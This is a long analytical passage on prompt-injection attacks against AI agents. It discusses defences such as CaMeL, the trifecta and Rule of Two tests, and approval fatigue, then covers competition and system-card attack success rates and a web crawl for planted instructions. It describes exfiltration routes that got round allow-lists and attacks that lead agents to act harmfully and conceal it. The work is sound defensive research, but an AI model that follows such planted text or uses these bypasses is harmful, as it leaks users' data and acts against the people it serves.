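CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if the user is the attacker. For example, it is not designed to stop a patient who talks a clinic's agent into opening someone else's records.

CaMeL also has trouble when a user asks it to follow a document's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes reruns in which one task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. Two planted attacks succeeded with the policies off, but the policies blocked them when switched on. CaMeL's own evaluation had excluded a similar case, a payment directed by a document, from the attacks CaMeL claims to stop.

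False information can also get through. If the reading model extracts the wrong refund amount from a buyer's letter, CaMeL stops the payment only if a policy requires the amount to come from the order record, and somebody has to write and maintain that policy. If the user only wants a summary of the letter, there may be no later action for a policy to block.

A policy also checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team whose rule is that an agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. They write this as:

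Always(open(ticket) ⇒ Eventually(closed(ticket)))

Because no single call can satisfy or break this rule, CaMeLoT checks the whole program before the agent runs any of it. If the program breaks a rule, the checker returns the steps that lead to the violation, and the planning model tries again. The checker treats each loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

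*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The adapted version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and misleading screen content could still affect what the agent did within its plan. Having several models compare what was on the screen raised token use to 6.57 times the undefended level, and some attacks still got through.

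### Two design tests

A developer can find many dangerous designs without running an attack. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a simple test based on the combination behind EchoLeak. An agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the test to cover other kinds of damage. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

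- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

Maria's assistant reads email from anyone, can open her private files and can send messages, so it fails both tests. Her employer has three ways to fix this, and each takes something away:

- The assistant could read email only from approved senders. Maria would then have to handle new clients herself, and an attacker who broke into the accountant's mailbox could still get text in.
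- It could lose access to her files and existing mail. There would be little to steal, but it couldn't find an invoice or check what she had promised someone.
- It could send messages only to approved addresses, or only after Maria had checked the draft. This probably costs her the least, since she could still get summaries and drafts without interruption.

If the assistant can delete Maria's files but can't send anything, it passes the trifecta test, because the attacker has no way to receive her data. It still fails the Rule of Two, because planted text could lead it to delete the files.

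Willison likes the Rule of Two but objected to a diagram that marked the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads strangers' text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter much, such as those in a sealed test environment. Meta relabelled the combination "lower risk". Meta also says in its article that the rule doesn't prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer based on planted text.

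Both tests depend on a correct list of what the agent can do. Before EchoLeak, someone might reasonably have left the links and images in Copilot's answers off that list.

### Closing the way out

Willison recommends removing the routes by which an attacker could get data out, because this usually reduces usefulness the least. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that closes off much of this access. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, turns off agent mode and deep research, and may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary answers. The user can still upload files and use ChatGPT's memory.

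The setting doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. It also doesn't apply to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company accounts, the administrator still has to decide which connected apps are safe. OpenAI offers the setting to people who handle sensitive data but doesn't recommend it for everyone, because it removes many of the features that make an agent useful.

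A less drastic option is an allow-list, which lets the agent contact only approved addresses. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got round such lists through a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses. Willison has collected similar cases:

- Salesforce's list included a web domain that had expired, and researchers simply bought it.
- The list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent, included Anthropic's own file service. An attacker could have an account there too and receive a victim's files in it.
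- Claude's chat product allowed its page-fetching tool to open links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used the choice of links to reveal a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

These allowlists worked as written but allowed more than the people who wrote them had realised. A short list of addresses that only the user's organisation controls is safer than a long list of well-known services, because anyone can open an account with most of those services.

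### When people approve everything

An approval prompt works best when the user can see that the action is unrelated to what they asked for, as with the resignation letter in OpenAI's test of Atlas.

People see a lot of approval prompts, and nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them, but an attentive user would also approve most routine commands, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company's experiment provides better evidence. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as we would expect if people get tired of checking.

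The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work, so they may have been less careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a filter that checks each action. The filter blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than the testers did, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

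Anthropic found that 62% of users had avoided some permission prompts, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Constant prompts can therefore leave users with less protection than occasional ones.

Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Some of these rejections surely reflect disagreement about how to write the software, not security concerns. But the rate suggests that people read a prompt when it appears less often and describes a decision they care about.

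Even an attentive user can miss an attack without the right information. Kiro asked the programmer to approve a web address but not the dangerous step, a later change to its settings. Willison describes a harder case, in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to download a helper program before running its tests. The command looks like normal preparation, so neither a person nor a filter can tell from the command alone that the helper steals the user's data. Running the agent on a machine that holds no valuable data would limit the damage, even if someone approved the command.

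CaMeL may ask the user about every unfamiliar address, and Willison worries that users will get used to agreeing. A better confirmation request would appear only for actions that are hard to undo, and would show the recipient, the exact content and the source of any value that came from outside text.

### Checks in the system that holds the data

Approval prompts are a poor way to protect one customer's data from another customer, because the person approving may be the attacker. The system that holds the data should control access to it, as with the clinic's patient records. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder is authorised to take. A company also has to verify whom the agent is acting for.

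This would have stopped the shop's chatbot from handing out other people's addresses, however persuasive the attacker was. It does much less against an indirect injection in Maria's mailbox, where the request comes from her own assistant and she is allowed to open the file. Giving the assistant a narrower token for each task would help. With a read-only token, the assistant can't forward an invoice, but Maria will have to send legitimate messages herself or grant permission again.

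No single check covers every attack. Chu makes the stronger claim that a defence at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows fairly directly from how the survey defines its layers, but many real attacks cross several layers, so defenders have more than one chance to stop them. The survey also found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, which makes claims about defences for an agent's memory especially hard to check.

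Of the defences in the table, training, labels and filters only make an attack less likely to succeed at the named step. Limits in the harness and back end can block that step completely if their rules cover the action.

| Attack | Training and labels | Filters | Limits in the harness | Checks in the back end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text that steals data | Following the text | Reading the text, if the filter recognises it | Sending the data, if every way out is closed | Opening data outside the token's scope |
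| Planted text that changes or deletes something | Following the text | Reading the text or calling the tool | Calling the tool, if it is missing or the user refuses | Making a change the token doesn't permit |
| Tampering with the user's task | Accepting the false rule or fact | Reading the text, though it may look ordinary | Using a value from the wrong source, if a policy forbids it | Completing an action that conflicts with the official record |
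| Gradual manipulation by the user | Giving the forbidden answer | Continuing the conversation, if the filter reads all of it | Calling a forbidden tool, but not writing a forbidden answer | Opening another person's records |
| Instructions saved in memory | Saving or later following them | Saving them, if the filter recognises them | Saving them, if memory is off or needs approval | Later actions outside the token's scope |
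| Text that spreads between agents | Copying the text | Passing it on | Sending it, if messages need approval | Actions beyond the receiving agent's permissions |
| A request that exploits a missing permission check | Little effect, because the request looks normal | Little effect, for the same reason | Calling the tool with more access than the user has | Returning data or making changes for the wrong person |

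## Success rates in tests and why they disagree

A well-known model usually has several published attack success rates. Those for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, range from 0.5% to 63%, and they could all be correct.

The 0.5% comes from the public competition that Gray Swan ran and Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Gray Swan also has a benchmark of strong attacks, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the model's results on it. Anthropic ran its own tests of the model as a browser agent.

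| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% |
| Public competition | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the competition | Reruns that succeeded | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 100 attempts | Cases with at least one success | 63.0% |
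| Anthropic's browser test, model alone | Attempts that succeeded | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with newer safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | 1.4% |

The first two rows describe the same attacks on the same model, and differ only in what they count.

### What counts as an attempt

The competition had 464 contestants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or a shop's order system, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through screenshots. Four of the 41 came from a trial round that the organisers left out of the main results. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary task and the contestant one place to put text, such as an email or a comment in a file.

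In 32 scenarios, an attack had to pass both judges: the program that checked for the harmful action and the language model that checked for concealment. Seven other scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

Contestants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to have it judged. The organisers call each try a chat and each request for judging a submission. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks, which gives two overall success rates:

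8,648 ÷ 271,588 = 3.2% of chats

8,648 ÷ 67,634 = 12.8% of submissions

The second rate overestimates how often an attempt works because it leaves out attempts that the contestants had already watched fail. The first may be slightly too low because it counts every unsubmitted chat as a failure, although a contestant could have overlooked a success. Dziemian and colleagues use chats as the denominator, including for all their rates for individual models, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

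Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the share of attempts that succeeded, but only about three times as vulnerable by the number of scenarios with at least one success. Contestants succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5, in about 12,000 attempts, and in all 37 against Gemini, in about 19,600. The success rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how much damage a stream of ordinary attacks would do. The scenario count is closer to what a developer needs to know before giving an agent a dangerous permission, since one working attack may be enough to do harm.

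The mix of scenarios also affects a model's overall rate. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents operating a computer and 2.5% against coding agents. Three of the models couldn't process images, so their overall rates leave out the computer scenarios. Gemini did especially badly in those, at 16.2%, compared with 8.9% in the tool scenarios. It would still have had the highest overall rate without those scenarios, but by a smaller margin.

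### Trying more than once

A success rate per attempt understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. The chance passes 50% at 139 attempts.

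Some developers publish results for both single and repeated attempts, so we can compare the formula with the measured results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. Those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from an extract of Anthropic's documentation in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
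|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, even after allowing for rounding, probably mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose there are 100 scenarios. In 10 of them each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and in the other 90 no attack ever works. The average chance is 0.5%, so the formula predicts at least one success in 39 scenarios after 100 attempts at each. The attacker will actually succeed in about 10, because more attempts don't help in the other 90.

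This holds for any mixture of easy and hard scenarios, as long as attempts within each scenario are independent. The formula's curve flattens as p rises, so the average result across different values of p is always below the result for the average p. The competition is another example. With 12,000 attempts spread evenly over 37 scenarios, Opus 4.5 would have faced about 324 in each, and a 0.5% chance per attempt would have led to at least one success in about 80% of the scenarios. Contestants succeeded in 35%. They probably didn't spread their attempts evenly, which would explain some of the gap.

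An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can also write a better one, so the chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that contestants neither ran out of ideas nor steadily improved. Against a few models, including Gemini, successes came faster for a while after about the first 4,000 attempts, possibly because someone reused a text that had worked.

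An attacker outside a competition may not get 100 attempts, because a spam filter may block the sender after the first few emails or the victim may notice something odd. The attacker also usually can't see what the assistant did with the text, so they may learn nothing from a failure. They can avoid both problems by practising on a private copy of the same product, but the copy won't contain the victim's emails or request.

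The formula also does not fit one text sent to 500 users of the same assistant, because those attempts may nearly all fail for the same reason.

### An upper bound on some attacks

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. They also faced no filters, because the organisers had asked developers to switch off any that normally run alongside the model.

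These conditions favor attackers, but the rates are not a strict maximum. More skilled contestants might have done better, and the $40,000 prize pool was small for 464 people. The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the rates. In most scenarios, an attack failed if the agent took the harmful action and then admitted it, though a user who has lost files may not care much whether the agent said so. Opus 4.5 passed the concealment check in about 24% of the runs in which it took the harmful action, so its rate of harmful actions must have been about 2%, four times the published figure. Counting all harmful actions only doubles Gemini's rate, to 16%.

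That check for concealment depended on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The language model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and an attack passed if every score was above 7. The organisers chose 7 from their experience with an earlier competition and didn't test it on the new data. A threshold of 6 or 8 would have changed the rates, but nobody has published by how much. The choice of judge has had large effects in tests of multi-turn attacks, so it could matter here too.

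All the models except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 also ran without extended reasoning, the text a model can generate for itself before it answers or acts. The organisers turned it off so that models with this feature wouldn't have an advantage over models without it. People often use these models with reasoning on, and it isn't clear whether that would make attacks succeed more or less often. When the organisers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning and 35% without. But Gemini had reasoning on throughout and still had the highest attack success rate in the competition.

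Contestants could choose which scenarios and models to attack, and a small number of skilled people contributed a large share of the successes. The organisers reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names, and between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models. The organisers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so it is unlikely that Opus 4.5 did well just because few people attacked it. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design, but because the names were hidden, contestants couldn't tell which models were Anthropic's.

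Smaller differences between models are less reliable. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, and many successful attacks failed when they ran them again. The paper gives a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents with tools, but an interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts were independent, and they were not. One contestant's template, with small changes, accounts for 63 of the successful attacks in the collection the organisers later analysed, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that contestant, some of the rates might have been noticeably lower.

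The paper reports intervals, which is unusual among AI benchmark studies. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The "single-turn" condition also limits what the results cover. The agent had one turn to respond, although it could call several tools during that turn. The attacker couldn't follow up, plant something in memory for a later conversation, or go through a second agent, so the competition can't put an upper bound on how often such attacks succeed. It also can't show how many planted texts are in circulation.

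### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan ran a larger competition before this one, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 people on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants broke every model in every scenario.

The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, although only 3.4% of attempts succeeded, probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. The per-attempt rate is almost the same as the 3.2% in the 2026 paper, so someone who compared that 3.2% with the 12.7% might wrongly conclude that agents had become four times as resistant.

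Even that comparison doesn't rule out improvement. The 2025 competition included direct attacks by the user, which succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, as well as indirect attacks, which succeeded in 27.1%. Unlike the later competition, it had no general requirement to hide the attack. The two competitions also used different models and scenarios.

Contestants in the 2025 competition broke every agent, making about 82,000 attempts per model. Contestants in the later competition made about 21,000 attempts per model and broke Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios. With four times as many attempts, the later contestants might have broken it in more. A claim that an agent can or can't be broken should include the number of attempts.

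Gray Swan has continued to run the indirect-injection competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its first model, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Developers have started using attacks from these rounds to test new models.

### Attacks that get old

Running a public competition for every new model would be slow and expensive, so developers mostly reuse attacks that worked before. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition. At first, a single attack broke most models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks raised the figure to nearly 100% for most models.

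By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped using that benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score, according to TechFeed. OpenAI has also retired two of its older prompt-injection tests.

A model can improve on an old test because it has become better at resisting planted text in general, or because it has become better at recognising the particular attacks in that test. The score alone doesn't show which. The second is a real possibility, since Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that people used on its models. Training on those attacks is a sensible way to make a model safer, but if the developer then tests the model on other attacks from the same competition, the result may overstate its resistance to new ones.

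OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published report on the model's tests and risks, allows a partial check on this. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks, both to help train Astra and in its internal tests. In those tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra, an 18-fold improvement. On attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold improvement. Using the formula to convert these results to single attempts raises the improvement to only about 3.5-fold.

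Astra was also more resistant than Sol in the outside test, but by much less than in the internal test. The margins probably differ because a model learns to resist the attacker it trained against better than other attackers. The two tests also used different scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

Success rates also depend on which models the reused attacks originally succeeded against. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and reran them on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks that succeeded against weak models will therefore produce a low success rate against a strong one.

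Suppose a benchmark has 900 attacks that never work on a certain model and 100 that work half the time. The success rate is 5%. If the organisers remove half of the useless attacks, the rate rises to 9%, although the model hasn't changed.

The reruns also changed the order of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the competition, but in the reruns attacks succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%) than against Gemini (45%).

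An adaptive attacker avoids some of these problems by writing new attacks for the model it faces. Reflection tested Beam with both fixed and adaptive attacks. The first tests used a single fixed message that posed as the user. It succeeded 3.1% of the time on one set of tasks and 3.6% on a second. When Reflection added a short paragraph telling the agent to ignore instructions in retrieved content, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. The same paragraph cut the rate for another model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1% on the first set.

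Gray Swan then attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade eventually succeeded in most scenarios. The Shade tests also used different agent software and tasks, so the change of attacker doesn't fully explain the contrast with the earlier 0.3%. Still, the contrast suggests that the 0.3% figure is a poor guide to how Beam would fare against a persistent attacker. Reflection says its first tests measure resistance to one fixed attack, not to attackers who adapt. Adaptive attacks had already defeated several defences that consisted of extra text in the prompt.

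The result of an adaptive test depends on how good the attacker is, so a low success rate could mean a strong model or a poor attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, for example, so it may be better at attacking some models than others.

### What developers publish

The table lists recent figures that developers published for their own models. Anthropic reported the Opus 5 results in July 2026, and they don't apply to the later Opus 5.5. "Not specified" means the sources named here don't give the condition.

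| Model | What the agent was doing | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, using tools, operating a computer | 1,130 fixed attacks from Gray Swan | 1 or 15 | Not specified | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% for at least one success in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, using tools, operating a computer | 1,810 fixed attacks from Gray Swan | 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% for at least one success |
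| GPT-6 Astra | Tasks in OpenAI's internal tests | GPT-Red | Counted singly | Not specified | 0.21% per attempt |
| Beam | Assistant tasks based on the AgentDojo benchmark | One fixed message | 949 runs | Warning in the prompt off, then on | 3.1%, then 0.3% |
| Beam | Assistant tasks based on the AgentDyn benchmark | One fixed message | 560 runs | Warning in the prompt off, then on | 3.6%, then 0% |
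| Beam | Coding and personal-assistant tasks | Shade, adaptive | Up to 200 per scenario | Not specified | At least one success in most scenarios |

The numbers in the last column come from different kinds of tests, so they don't form a ranking. Astra's 0.21% and Beam's 0.3% are similar, but the first comes from an automated attacker writing many attacks and the second from a single message that never changed. The tests also define "attempt" differently. In the tests with Gray Swan's fixed attacks, 15 attempts probably means 15 texts from the collection, none revised after a failure, while Shade can try something different on each of its 200 attempts.

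The first two rows are the most similar, but the companies used different selections of attacks, so we can't conclude that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant as Astra. We know the selection matters because both companies also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and its result for 15 attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

Sol could serve as a rough basis for comparing the two. If attacks were about three-quarters as effective in Anthropic's test, Astra's 8.5% would become about 6%, still well above the 2.0% for Opus 5. This makes it more likely that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, at least to attacks of this kind. The comparison isn't conclusive, because attacks that are less effective against one model may not be less effective against another by the same proportion. OpenAI also says it tested Astra with safeguards on, but doesn't say this for Sol.

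Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons between tests. In the results Anthropic published, the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was lowest for four Claude models: Opus 5 (2.0%), Mythos 5 (2.6%), Opus 4.8 (5.5%) and Sonnet 5 (5.9%). The best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark (16.5%). Sol did slightly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.8%). Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the attacks came from competitions it didn't run, and the gap between 5.9% and 16.5% is hard to explain as chance. In OpenAI's test, Astra clearly did better than Sol.

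Even a fair ranking on one test may not hold on another. In OpenAI's own tests of the three versions of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates make Sol the least resistant of the three, but Schneier on Security reports that it was the most resistant in Anthropic's results.

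In Reflection's results, too, two models looked about equally safe on one set of tasks but not on the other. On the first set, its fixed message succeeded 3.1% of the time against Beam and 3.0% against Muse Glimmer, another Meta model. On the second, the same message succeeded 3.6% of the time against Beam and 17.0% against Muse Glimmer.

Companies also differ in how much they publish. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of agent and showed how some results worsened with more attempts. OpenAI reported a single score for one kind of agent, based on known attacks. Google published no injection results in its documents for Gemini 3, and Meta reported results from one public benchmark. OpenAI has published more since then, including results for 15 attempts.

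A developer that publishes difficult tests can look worse than one that publishes easy tests or none. Opus 4.6 has a reported attack success rate of 78.6% because Anthropic gave an attacker 200 attempts and published the result. Ulurmak and Kurban treat system cards as good evidence of what a company tested, but not as independent evidence that its model is safer than another.

### Resisting by failing

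Some agents have low attack success rates partly because they aren't capable enough to carry out instructions, whether the attacker's or the user's.

Reflection marks one such case. Its fixed message succeeded only 4.6% of the time against Nemotron 3 Ultra on the tasks based on AgentDyn, slightly more than the 3.6% against Beam. But without an attack, Nemotron completed only 21.7% of those tasks, while Beam completed 83.3%. A more capable version of Nemotron might complete more of the attacker's tasks as well as more of the user's. CaMeL's perfect result against attacks needs the same caution because it also completed few ordinary tasks, although its design does block attacks.

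Conversely, an attack can fail and still do damage. On the same tasks, the planted message never succeeded against GLM-5.3, so its attack success rate was zero. But the model completed 85.0% of the tasks without the message and 80.0% with it, so the message apparently kept some users from getting what they had asked for. The 85.0% figure is based on only 60 tasks, so the true difference could be smaller or larger.

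A more useful result would be the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task and ignored the attacker's. Reflection graded the two separately, so its figures give only a range for that share. On the tasks based on AgentDojo, Beam completed 86.9% of users' tasks under attack, and the attack succeeded in 3.1% of runs. The share is 83.8% if every successful attack happened in a run that also completed the user's task, and 86.9% if none did. Inkling 1T completed 51.2% of the tasks and the attack succeeded in 43.4% of runs, so its range is much wider, from 7.8% to 51.2%.

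### A model's score and a product's

Most of these tests measure a model, not a finished product with its own filters and permission checks. In Anthropic's browser tests, an automated attacker allowed 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of its attempts against Opus 4.5 alone. The attacker's success rate against the same model was 7.6% with Anthropic's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

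The safeguards helped less in a test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer, where they reduced the chance of at least one successful attack in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding test, the same model's rate over 200 attempts was zero, but that result doesn't measure the risk of letting the model operate employees' computers.

A product can also be less safe than its model's score suggests. Reflection's 0.3% for Beam depends on a paragraph that Reflection's own agent software adds to the prompt. Anyone can download Beam and run it with other software that lacks this paragraph or lets the agent send email without asking.

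Headlines often leave out these distinctions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, especially since it concerns Anthropic's own software and not only the model. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of what users do, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). They weren't, and the next attacker may try something that the test didn't include. Some attacks on Opus 5 also succeeded in Gray Swan's test, which covers other kinds of agent.

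TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in the company's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The same caution applies to all the other figures.

Tests on finished products would remove part of the uncertainty. Gray Swan has started a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect injections that work on agents as companies ship them. Reflection is among the sponsors and has entered Beam.

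## Attacks observed in use and the incidents that go uncounted

Even a contest on finished products can't measure how often people attack those products outside the contest, or how often they succeed. Researchers can get some idea of how common attacks are by searching the web for planted instructions, but they will find only public ones. Successful attacks are counted only if somebody notices them, works out what caused them and tells others.

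### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Most of the phrases were variations on an order to ignore earlier instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website) and found 27,860 matches.

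Many of the matches came from tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers labelled similar matches in groups and kept 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts.

| Who put the text there | Instructions | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
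| Someone with a listing on the site, such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The Reddit comment that took over Comet would belong in the last row. Users wrote very few of the instructions, but theirs appeared on 28% of the hosts. A commenter usually writes a text once, whereas an operator can add the same line to every page of a site. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display.

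To study what people wanted these texts to achieve, Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. The paper's abstract gives this total next to the 1.2 billion addresses, but only 12,075 of the instructions came from those addresses. The researchers had searched Censys and Shodan specifically for the phrases, so those results can't show how common the phrases are.

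In the larger collection, 4,093 instructions were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. Only 13 asked for private data, and 157 contained destructive commands or something similar. One instruction can count towards several of these figures.

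The largest group, 8,894 instructions, is meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them output nonsense. The researchers classify these as offensive, but a site owner who feeds random numbers to a program copying his articles would probably call it self-defence. The figure of 12,075 therefore counts texts addressed to machines, most of which are not crimes in any ordinary sense.

The researchers found copies of 8,620 of the pages from a year earlier in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of those copies already contained planted text.

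### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different planted instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. Each model received every page in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total, and the researchers read all the answers.

| What the model received | Followed the planted text | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
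| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The server's raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8.0% of the plain-text instructions, the highest rate the paper reports. Larger and commercial models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of them. Across all runs, the models followed the instructions 81 times, or 1.6% of the time.

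The researchers think structure helps because it contains signs that text is hidden. For example, a model can detect from the page's code that a paragraph has a font size of zero. Once software strips out the code, that paragraph looks like any other.

The failed runs complicate this explanation, because long pages overflowed some models' contexts and a model that produces no output can't follow an attacker's instructions. Excluding those runs raises the rate to about 1.4% for full code and about 0.3% for raw responses, both still well below 3.9%. The true gap may be narrower, though, because the small models that failed most often were also the most likely to follow the attacker's instructions.

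Some models may also never have received the instruction. Instructions in an HTTP header appear only in the raw response, so if the sample included any, the models could not have seen them in the other three forms. The same would happen in real use if a harness passed on a page without its headers.

The test was simulated but used real planted text. The models had no tools, and obeying the planted instructions was often harmless. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

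If an agent read pages at random and obeyed planted instructions 1.6% of the time, it would follow one about once in every eight million pages (0.000008 × 0.016). This is a poor estimate of anyone's actual risk, because agents don't read pages at random and attackers will choose pages their victims are likely to visit. But it suggests that agents seldom encounter planted text that works during ordinary browsing, at least of the kind this search could find.

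### Four companies look for attacks

Four companies published similar searches in 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, released *Fooling AI Agents* in March. In April, Google described a search of Common Crawl, and Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* listed pages found by the security company Forcepoint. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two groups of malicious sites.

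| Report | What it searched | What it counted | Did an attack succeed? | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases, plus percentages without a total | None shown | Web filtering, a secure browser and AI security products |
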